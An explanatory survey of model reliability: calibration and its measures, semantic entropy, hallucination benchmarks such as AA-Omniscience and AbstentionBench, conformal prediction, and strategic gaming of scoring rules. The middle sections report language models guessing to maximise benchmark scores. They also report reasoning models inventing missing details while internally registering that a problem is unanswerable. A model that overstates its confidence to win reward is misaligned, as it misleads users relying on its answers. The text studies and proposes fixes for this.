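Ablation tests whether a pattern contributes to a model's output. The forecast can succeed without such a contribution, because it requires only that the pattern and the rule tend to occur in the same models. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Backup mechanisms could explain why ablation did so little on familiar strings. The effects of ablation on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24), so ablating a component on ordinary data is a poor guide to what it does after the data change.

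However, the reversal appears only when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the forecast does, ablation tends to weaken nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones, so the heads that clearly work against the rule are not quite the same heads that predict it.

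The reversal also didn't recur in a second task, in which 79 larger Transformers turned statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". The presence of a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences again predicted that a model would use the correct rule, with an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out models. Ablating those heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

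### Causal features and correct answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether individual answers from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct were right, and found that features that cause the model's answers were the best predictors after the data changed.

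One of the five tasks asks whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier research had found a part of the activations that carries an intermediate result of this comparison. The main method, counterfactual simulation, copies that part from the run on a new question into runs on questions the model is known to answer correctly. If the model is solving the new question in its usual way, the copied result should change the other answers as the known mechanism predicts. The more often this happens, the more likely the new answer is to be right.

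Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence and with ordinary probes on its activations. On familiar price questions, a probe at the last word of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency format changed, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten shifted settings. In one of the other two, a test with longer prompts, the model's confidence in its answer did better (0.931 against 0.860).

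Li and colleagues compare many models and predict which rule each will follow. A by-product of learning a rule can be good evidence that a model learned it, as long as models that learned the rule usually have the by-product. Huang and colleagues instead compare many answers from one model and predict whether each is correct. A feature that plays no part in producing an answer may correlate with its correctness on familiar questions by coincidence, and the correlation can disappear when the questions use a new currency format.

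The two studies also changed the data in different ways. Huang and colleagues changed details such as spelling, language or wording but kept the correct way to solve each task the same. Li and colleagues chose strings on which two previously successful rules give different answers. A mechanism that works normally is good evidence that the model's answer is right in the first case, but in the second a model can apply its usual rule perfectly and still be wrong.

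Each method also needs something that most users of a model lack. Counterfactual simulation requires knowing the model's mechanism, and its advantage largely disappeared on familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers understand only part of how the model finds its answers. Li and colleagues needed a population of similar models to learn which attention patterns go with which rule. Training those models took about 25 hours on a high-end graphics processor, but nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model for the same purpose.

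## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Many models attach a probability to each answer. Anyone can read it without knowing how the model works, but it is useful only if it agrees with how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if

P(answer is right | stated confidence is p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1.

The lender can be unsure about an applicant for two reasons. Two people with the same income, savings and top-ups can have different luck, and one may lose a job. Researchers call uncertainty from such chance events aleatoric, and more records of the same kind won't reduce it. The lender is also unsure about customers with phone contracts, but only because it has few records of them. Researchers call uncertainty from missing data epistemic. The boundary between the two depends on which inputs the lender uses. If it also recorded how secure each job was, it could predict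 some of what had looked like luck.

A single probability doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because outcomes vary among similar cases or because it has seen too few such cases. A model that gives a loan applicant a 50% chance of repaying may have been trained on thousands of similar applicants, half of whom repaid, or on none.

### Measuring calibration

A common way to turn the lending model's scores into probabilities is Platt scaling, which uses past loans with known outcomes to fit the numbers a and b in

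probability of repayment = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b)).

If a = 0.1 and b = −4, a score of 48 becomes 69% and a score of 50 becomes 73%.

Suppose that a model has given 100 borrowers one of three probabilities, and that all the loans have now come due.

| Stated probability | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

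A reliability diagram plots the share repaid against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 is below the diagonal because the model was overconfident, and the point for 0.5 is above it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07.

Most models output many different probabilities, so the investigator has to sort them into bins, and the ECE depends on the bins chosen. With all 100 loans in one bin, the average stated probability would be 0.76 and the share repaid 0.73, giving an ECE of only 0.03. The ECE also depends on chance. On a sample this small, even a perfectly calibrated model with these three probabilities would have an average ECE of about 0.05. The gap at 0.5 could easily be luck, but the overconfidence at 0.9 is probably real, since a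 true rate of 90% would produce 40 or fewer repayments out of 50 only about 2% of the time.

A model can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If it gave every borrower a probability of 0.73, its ECE would be zero, but the lender couldn't use it to choose between applicants. For this reason, researchers also report the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Lower is better, and the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. The original model scores 0.198 and the constant one 0.197, so by this measure the original is no better. The score splits into three parts that show why:

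Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability = 0.197 − 0.006 + 0.007.

Uncertainty is 0.73 × 0.27, which depends only on the borrowers. Resolution measures how far the three groups' repayment rates differ from the average. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better. The model separates good borrowers from bad ones, but its miscalibration cancels the benefit. If the lender replaced the three probabilities with the observed rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the Brier score on these loans would fall to 0.191.

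Neither measure checks calibration within subgroups. The 30 borrowers given a 0.7 probability of repaying might include 10 with phone contracts, of whom 5 repaid, and 20 with prepaid phones, of whom 16 repaid. The prediction matches the overall repayment rate of 70%, but it is too high for borrowers with contracts, who repaid 50% of the time, and too low for those with prepaid phones, who repaid 80% of the time.

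### Temperature scaling

Small neural networks of the early 2000s were usually well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that larger, later networks were more accurate but overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, a 5-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%.

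Guo and colleagues suggest that poor calibration arises because training can still reduce the loss by raising a large network's confidence after it has learned to classify almost every training image correctly. In one network, this slightly improved accuracy on new images but made the probabilities worse. Calibration was also worse in deeper networks and in wider ones, though the researchers did not claim to have proved the cause.

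Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the finished network with a single number T:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Divide all the network's logits by T before converting them into probabilities.
3. Choose the T that minimises the average of −log(probability given to the right class) on those examples.

Dividing logits of 5, 1 and 0 by a temperature of T = 2 gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 97.6% to 82%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

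A single temperature can't correct every pattern of errors. In the loan example, T = 1.5 turns 0.9 into 0.81, which is nearly right, but it also turns 0.7 into 0.64 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The ECE falls only from 0.07 to 0.045. Temperature scaling works best on a network that is overconfident throughout, as networks usually were in 2017.

Calibration can also change the explanations that attribution methods produce. *Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefov, 2022) compared saliency maps for image classifiers before and after calibration. The maps changed even with temperature scaling, which never changes the predicted class. For two methods that hide parts of the image and measure the change in confidence, the maps also became more faithful: removing the highlighted pixels reduced confidence faster. Integrated Gradients improved little. Because these saliency maps explain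 the model's score, an overconfident score can distort them even when the predicted class is the same.

### Ensembles and shifted data

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. The developer runs every network on the input and averages their probabilities. Suppose five networks give a customer with a phone contract probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.55. The average for a prepaid customer might also be 0.55, but with all five probabilities between 0.53 and 0.57. The disagreement about the contract customer is a sign of missing data, while the agreement on a middling probability for the prepaid customer suggests noise.

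Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether models stay calibrated when the data changes. They distorted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. As the distortion increased, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated. Temperature scaling did well on undistorted images, but its ECE rose sharply on distorted ones because the value of T chosen for the original data was no longer suitable.

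Ensembles of ten networks performed better than the other methods under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the advantage didn't come from size alone. But ensembles don't protect against every kind of unfamiliar input. In a simpler experiment with networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods were highly confident about images that weren't digits.

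Some earlier findings about overconfidence are now out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer image classifiers, especially those that do not use the convolutional designs of 2017, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened less when the test data differed from the training data. Larger models are therefore not inevitably overconfident, and a developer has to measure overconfidence in each model.

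### What a language model's confidence refers to

A language model computes a probability for each token it might write next. On a multiple-choice question the answer is one letter, so the letter's probability is the model's confidence in that answer. For longer answers, multiplying the token probabilities gives only the probability of one exact wording. If a model writes "Canberra" 50% of the time and "It's Canberra" 30% of the time, its confidence in Canberra as the answer is 80%, the sum of the two.

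Users can also ask a model to state its confidence in words, which requires no access to token probabilities. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such statements had limited accuracy and generalized poorly to new kinds of questions. It also cites evidence that extra training can improve them.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed this into semantic entropy, which they published in Nature in 2024. The procedure samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

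semantic entropy = −Σ share(c) × ln share(c),

where share(c) is the fraction of answers in group c. If eight answers out of ten mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the result is 0.50. If all ten agree, it is zero. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated every wording as a different answer.

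Two examples from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show where semantic entropy works and where it fails. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, so the entropy is ln 3 = 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, so the entropy is at most ln 2 = 0.69, although the right answer is 1. Comparing samples can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. Semantic entropy is also not a probability, so the user still has to calibrate it against questions with known answers.

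### How further training can spoil calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions helpfully. Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss, −log(probability given to the actual text), is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true rates. For example, suppose a model gives 0.9 to an answer that is right 70% of the time, and 0.1 to the only alternative. Its average loss is 0.76, but it would be 0.61 if the model gave 0.7 and 0.3.

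Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can make a model's probabilities overconfident. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A and B in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives A gets an average of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

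OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows a change of this kind. On multiple-choice questions, the model's ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after further training that included reinforcement learning. Human preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers, and that a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score such answers higher.

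### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, use this kind of reasoning to explain why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Some errors start in pretraining. A fact such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they predict that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

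Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage models from replying "I don't know" by optimising them for tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects

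p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
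|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows what a model should do to maximise its score. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them, so they can't say how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. The proposal also assumes that a model can distinguish answers with a 60% chance of being correct from those with a 90% chance. It has only three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know"), so a date that is off by a day is penalised as heavily as an invented court case. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this last limit.

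Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that declined even 30% of their questions, and that estimating uncertainty properly would make each answer more expensive. This objection gives companies a reason to set a low confidence threshold for answering casual questions. It has less force in medicine or law, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one.

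### Questions that have no answer

A model should also decline some questions however much it knows, because they leave out information that more training data wouldn't supply. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' examples, a dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the user asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight.

AbstentionBench has over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. The main measure is recall:

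recall = (questions the model rightly declined) ÷ (questions it should have declined).

A reply counts as declining if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether 20 models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Larger models in the same family were hardly better at declining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less on average than the versions without it, even on mathematics. They often invented the missing detail, or expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Allowing longer reasoning raised accuracy on ordinary questions but generally made the models worse at declining. Telling models to watch for unanswerable questions helped.

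These models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are old, so their recall figures don't describe current models. The effect of reasoning training is still informative because it matches the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. Training on problems that always have an answer doesn't reward a model for declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, at least part of the problem comes from what training rewards, and developers could correct that part.

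### Rewarding accurate confidence

Mehul Damani and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method has a model give an answer and a confidence q, and subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, and a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. In general, the best choice is to set q to the true probability p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

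In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this reward improved it without reducing accuracy. It also improved calibration on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The method needs questions with checkable answers, so it is harder to apply to advice or long reports.

### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test with a penalty for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models could not search the web, and the instructions told them that declining was better than a wrong answer. The test reports two main results besides accuracy:

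net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ (all questions),

hallucination rate = (wrong) ÷ (all questions not answered correctly).

The net score is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a threshold of 50%. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, answering 39% of questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or 0.81 × 61% ≈ 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

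Scores have risen quickly since. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 33, on an early 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, and GPT-6 Astra later had the best with 44. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 still has a net score of 67 on it, with 79% accuracy.

These two figures imply that Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% of all questions. When it does answer, it is right about 87% of the time, compared with about 44% for GPT-5 a year earlier (ignoring partly correct answers). But it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Most of the improvement in its net score over the 2025 models comes from knowing more.

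Other models decline far more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the test, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest. A model can reach zero by declining every question, so the hallucination rate means little without the accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, accuracy on the original test rose with model size but the hallucination rate did not fall.

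Two versions of the same model can differ mainly in how readily they answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the change that Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its main index now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. This combination can lower a very accurate model's score when it correctly answers questions it used to decline. If Fable 5.2 did so on another 1% of the questions, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but wrong answers would go from 57% to 60% of the questions it didn't get right. Its total from the two components would fall slightly, even though its net score would rise.

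The best model also depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, as it would with a 90% threshold, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat that if it answered just 6% of the questions correctly. The comparison may be unfair to Fable 5.2, because the instructions didn't specify the size of the penalty, and a model told that it would lose 9 points might decline to answer more often. A hospital or law firm could test the models by stating its own threshold in the prompt and counting the right and wrong answers.

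## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction lets a user choose an error rate in advance. It produces a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer with a confidence attached. For an error rate of 10%, for example, the set is built to contain the true answer 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method in the 1990s. It works with any model, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated.

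The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and then leave it fixed.
2. Run it on n held-out examples, the calibration set, and give each one a score for how badly the true answer fits the prediction. If the answer is a number, the score can be the size of the error.
3. Choose an error target α. The threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
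4. For a new case, return every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose again that the lending model's score predicts a borrower's later repayment rating. The lender has records of 99 past borrowers that it did not use to fit the formula. For an error target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 17 points, the prediction set for applicant A, whose score is 48, is 31 to 65.

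When the answers are categories, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the true answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives A a 69% chance of repayment and a 31% chance of default, A's set contains both. If it gives another applicant a 90% chance of repayment, that applicant's set contains only repayment.

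### Why the guarantee holds

The proof rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the examples carries no information. Any reordering of the 99 borrowers and the new applicant must be as likely as any other. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard argument, which is short:

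1. The model is fixed, so the 100 scores are exchangeable too.
2. The new applicant's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties.
3. The set contains the true answer if the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This happens exactly when its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower.
4. The probability of that is 90 ÷ 100 = 90%.

In general, the coverage (the probability that the set contains the true answer) is k ÷ (n + 1). Rounding k up makes this at least 1 − α, and ties can only increase it. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or the data to follow any particular distribution. With too few calibration examples, however, the method has to return every possible answer. For example, at a 10% target error rate, eight examples would give k = 9, but there is no ninth score.

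The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, and the lender has only one. The coverage from one set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points if the set has 99 examples, and by about 1 point if it has 999. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, and shortfalls this small don't show that the method failed.

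### How large the sets become

A weak model gets the same coverage as a strong one but needs larger sets. *MRC-Net* describes a classifier of plant diseases, tested on three image collections with a 10% error target. On two of them, coverage was about 90% and nearly every set contained a single disease. On the third, PlantDoc, the model's top prediction was right only 38.9% of the time. Coverage was still 90.8%, but the sets contained 2.68 diseases on average and only 29% contained just one.

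At worst, the sets contain every possible answer. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* applied several versions of the method to a model that grades narrowing of the spinal canal. With a 5% error target, one version achieved 100% coverage by including all four grades, which is no help to a doctor. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* used a model to predict whether patients with lung cancer will respond to treatment. It accepted 80% coverage because a target of 90% or 95% would have produced many more sets containing both answers.

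Sets with a single answer can also be wrong more often than the target error rate. Suppose half of the lender's sets contain both repayment and default, and the other half contain only one of them. The sets with both can't be wrong, so if 10% of all sets are wrong, 20% of the single-answer sets are.

### Coverage for a group or a person

Like overall accuracy, average coverage can hide large differences between groups. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports such a gap on chest X-rays. Standard conformal prediction made 490 errors in 4,900 cases, exactly matching the 10% target error rate, but coverage was 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other.

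Ideally, coverage would be 90% among people exactly like applicant A. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a new proof of an older result that no method can achieve this for every distribution and still return useful sets. If income varies continuously, no past borrower has exactly A's income. A second population could then be identical except that people with exactly A's inputs have ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100. Past data from the two populations would look the same, so the method would return the same sets for both. In the second population, the set for A's inputs must include 90% of the scale on average to have 90% coverage, so it must be that large in the first population too, even if A's rating is easy to predict there.

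The lender could do equally well by ignoring A's details and returning the whole scale 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10% of the time. If the answer can be any number, the average set is infinitely long. The result applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. The textbook interval for linear regression does have the right coverage for each combination of inputs if the relationship is linear and the errors are normal with a constant spread.

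Coverage can be guaranteed for groups because groups recur in the data. The lender can calibrate separate thresholds for prepaid and contract customers, and the proof then holds within each group. With 50 contract customers and a 10% target, their threshold is the 46th smallest of their scores. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) treats the single threshold as a regression with only a constant term and generalises it by adding terms for overlapping groups. Someone still has to choose the groups, and no version can calibrate for people whom the lender has always refused.

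### When the data change

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability, because the new case no longer comes from the same source as the calibration set. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. Intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of ordinary test cases. Changing the mix of inputs lowered coverage to 82.2%.

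They corrected this by giving each calibration score an importance weight, as in the estimate of a model's error after a covariate shift. The threshold is the smallest q for which

(total weight of calibration scores up to q) ÷ (total weight of all calibration scores + weight of the new case) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the calibration set has 79 salaried borrowers with a weight of 0.5 each and 20 self-employed borrowers with a weight of 3 each, and the new applicant is self-employed. The total weight is 39.5 + 60 + 3 = 102.5, so a weight of at most 10.25 can lie above the threshold. The applicant's own weight counts for 3 of that. The remaining 7.25 allows at most two self-employed borrowers above the threshold. Without weights, nine borrowers have scores above the threshold, and all nine could be self-employed.

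Weighting brought coverage in the noise experiment back to 90.8%, or 91.0% when the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier. Coverage varied more from trial to trial because a few heavily weighted examples dominated the calculation. As before, the weights can't correct for a recession.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow for any kind of change. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data, usually giving recent examples more. If the examples are independent,

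loss of coverage ≤ 2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new case, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If a recession raises everyone's chance of default from 10% to 20%, dᵢ is 0.1 for borrowers from before the recession. Suppose 49 of the 99 calibration examples are from before the recession and the other 50 are recent. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most 2 × 4.9 ÷ 100, or 9.8 percentage points. Giving the old examples a weight of 0.1 lowers this limit to 1.8 points, but the calibration set is then only about as informative as 60 equally weighted examples.

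The lender doesn't know d in advance, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying coverage. It also doesn't measure whether the sets are informative, since setting every weight to zero reduces the loss to zero but makes the interval include every number. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of standard intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while weights that favoured recent data kept coverage close to the target. If the data haven't changed, fixed weights preserve the original guarantee.

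### When people respond to the model

A lender's own rule can break exchangeability. The calibration borrowers applied before anyone knew that phone top-ups raise the score, but the new applicant may know. The order of the examples then matters, because only the new applicant could react to the rule. Suppose A's true rating will be 35, inside the set from 31 to 65. If A buys another 50 points of top-ups, the score rises by 10 and the set becomes 41 to 75, which no longer contains the true rating.

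In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024) simulated such behaviour by students at risk of dropping out, spammers and online sellers. With ordinary models and a 90% target, standard conformal prediction covered only 15–57% of cases. Their method lists the changes people might make and gives each calibration example its worst score under any of them. This raised coverage to 87–92%. On the spam data, which has only two possible answers, an ordinary model's prediction sets grew by 0.8 to 1.1 answers on average. The method generally offers no protection if people put in more effort than the listed changes require.

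A lender could instead retrain and recalibrate after people have responded, but they may then respond to the new rule. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines what is possible once this process has settled. L measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such situation unless it returns all possible answers. If L is below 1, the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much. When manipulation was simulated in real credit records, the coverage of standard intervals fell well below 90%. Retraining and fresh calibration data kept coverage near the target, but the intervals were much wider.

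### Filtering a language model's claims

A language model can write so many different answers that a set of them would be useless. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to delete doubtful claims from a single answer instead. The procedure splits each calibration answer into claims, scores each claim by how well supported it seems, and labels it true or false. An answer's score is the highest score among its false claims. The threshold is again the kth smallest of these answer scores, and the procedure deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the threshold. By the same proof as before, the probability that all the remaining claims are true is at least 1 − α.

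*IntroConformal* (2026) applies this to descriptions of images. Shown a photograph of three baseball players, the model LLaVA-1.5 made six claims, two of them false. The false claim that every player was holding a bat scored 0.619, and the other, about the players' teamwork, scored 0.882. The four true claims scored between 0.947 and 0.972, so a filter with a threshold of 0.940 removed only the two false ones.

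In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure on short biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions, giving the models a reference text for each. At high targets, many answers lost all their claims. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct, so a filter can meet its target by deleting every claim. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers keep at least one claim and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

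The guarantee also failed when the calibration data didn't match the answers. When the researchers used 50 claims from GPT-4 as calibration data for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with only true claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell below the target when they replaced a quarter of the true claims in the biographies with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

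How much of an answer is kept depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Larger language models were not consistently better at scoring. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement did as well as language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Deleting claims one at a time can also ruin an argument, because later claims may depend on a deleted one. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a stricter standard, "coherent factuality", which requires the remaining claims to form a logically consistent argument. Applying it requires a correct map of the dependencies between claims, which users may not have.

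## How people who are scored can game a model

The number of books in a household is a good predictor of how well its children do at school. But if a school used that number to choose its pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce gaming and connects it to Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

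### A game between lender and applicant

Hardt and colleagues describe scoring as a game with two moves. The lender publishes its rule. Each applicant then replaces their inputs x with whichever inputs x′ give the largest value of

benefit of the decision on x′ − cost of changing x to x′.

The lender wants to make as many correct decisions as possible. Whether a decision is correct depends on the original inputs, because the changes don't make anyone a better or worse borrower.

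Applicant A scores 48 and needs 2 more points. Suppose the loan is worth 15 to A, and raising top-ups by one unit costs 1, raising income by one unit costs 10, and raising savings by one unit costs 6.

| A raises | Units needed | Cost | Value of the loan minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ups | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Income | 4 | 40 | −25 |
| Savings | 6.7 | 40 | −25 |

A buys the top-ups, and so does every other applicant with an original score between 47 and 50, because spending just under 15 on them adds almost 3 points. In the lender's past data, top-ups were a good sign of income. Now an applicant with top-ups of 60 may have an income of 40, as A does, so top-ups no longer reliably indicate income. The lender caused this distribution shift itself by scoring applicants on their top-ups.

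The lender could respond by raising the threshold to 53. Everyone who started above 50 can reach 53, and nobody who started below 50 can, so the lender approves the same people as it would have without gaming. But applicants who started between 50 and 53 now have to buy phone credit they don't need to get a loan they would otherwise have received. The correction also assumes that everyone faces the same costs. If customers with phone contracts pay 3 per unit because they need a second phone, spending 15 raises their score by only one point, and those who started at 51 lose a loan they deserved. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies in which making a rule more robust to gaming increased such burdens and unfairness.

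Hardt and colleagues found the best possible rule for a class of costs that they call separable. Every set of inputs has a price, and moving to a dearer set costs the difference. With the costs in the table,

price = 10 × income + 6 × savings + 1 × top-ups.

Applicants whose inputs have the same price can imitate one another for free, so no published rule can separate them. The lender can therefore approve everyone whose inputs have a price above some threshold t without losing accuracy. This rule gives income ten times the weight of top-ups, compared with 2.5 times in the original formula. To choose t, the lender takes past borrowers with known outcomes, assumes that everyone with an original price above t − 15 will be approved, and picks the t that produces the fewest errors.

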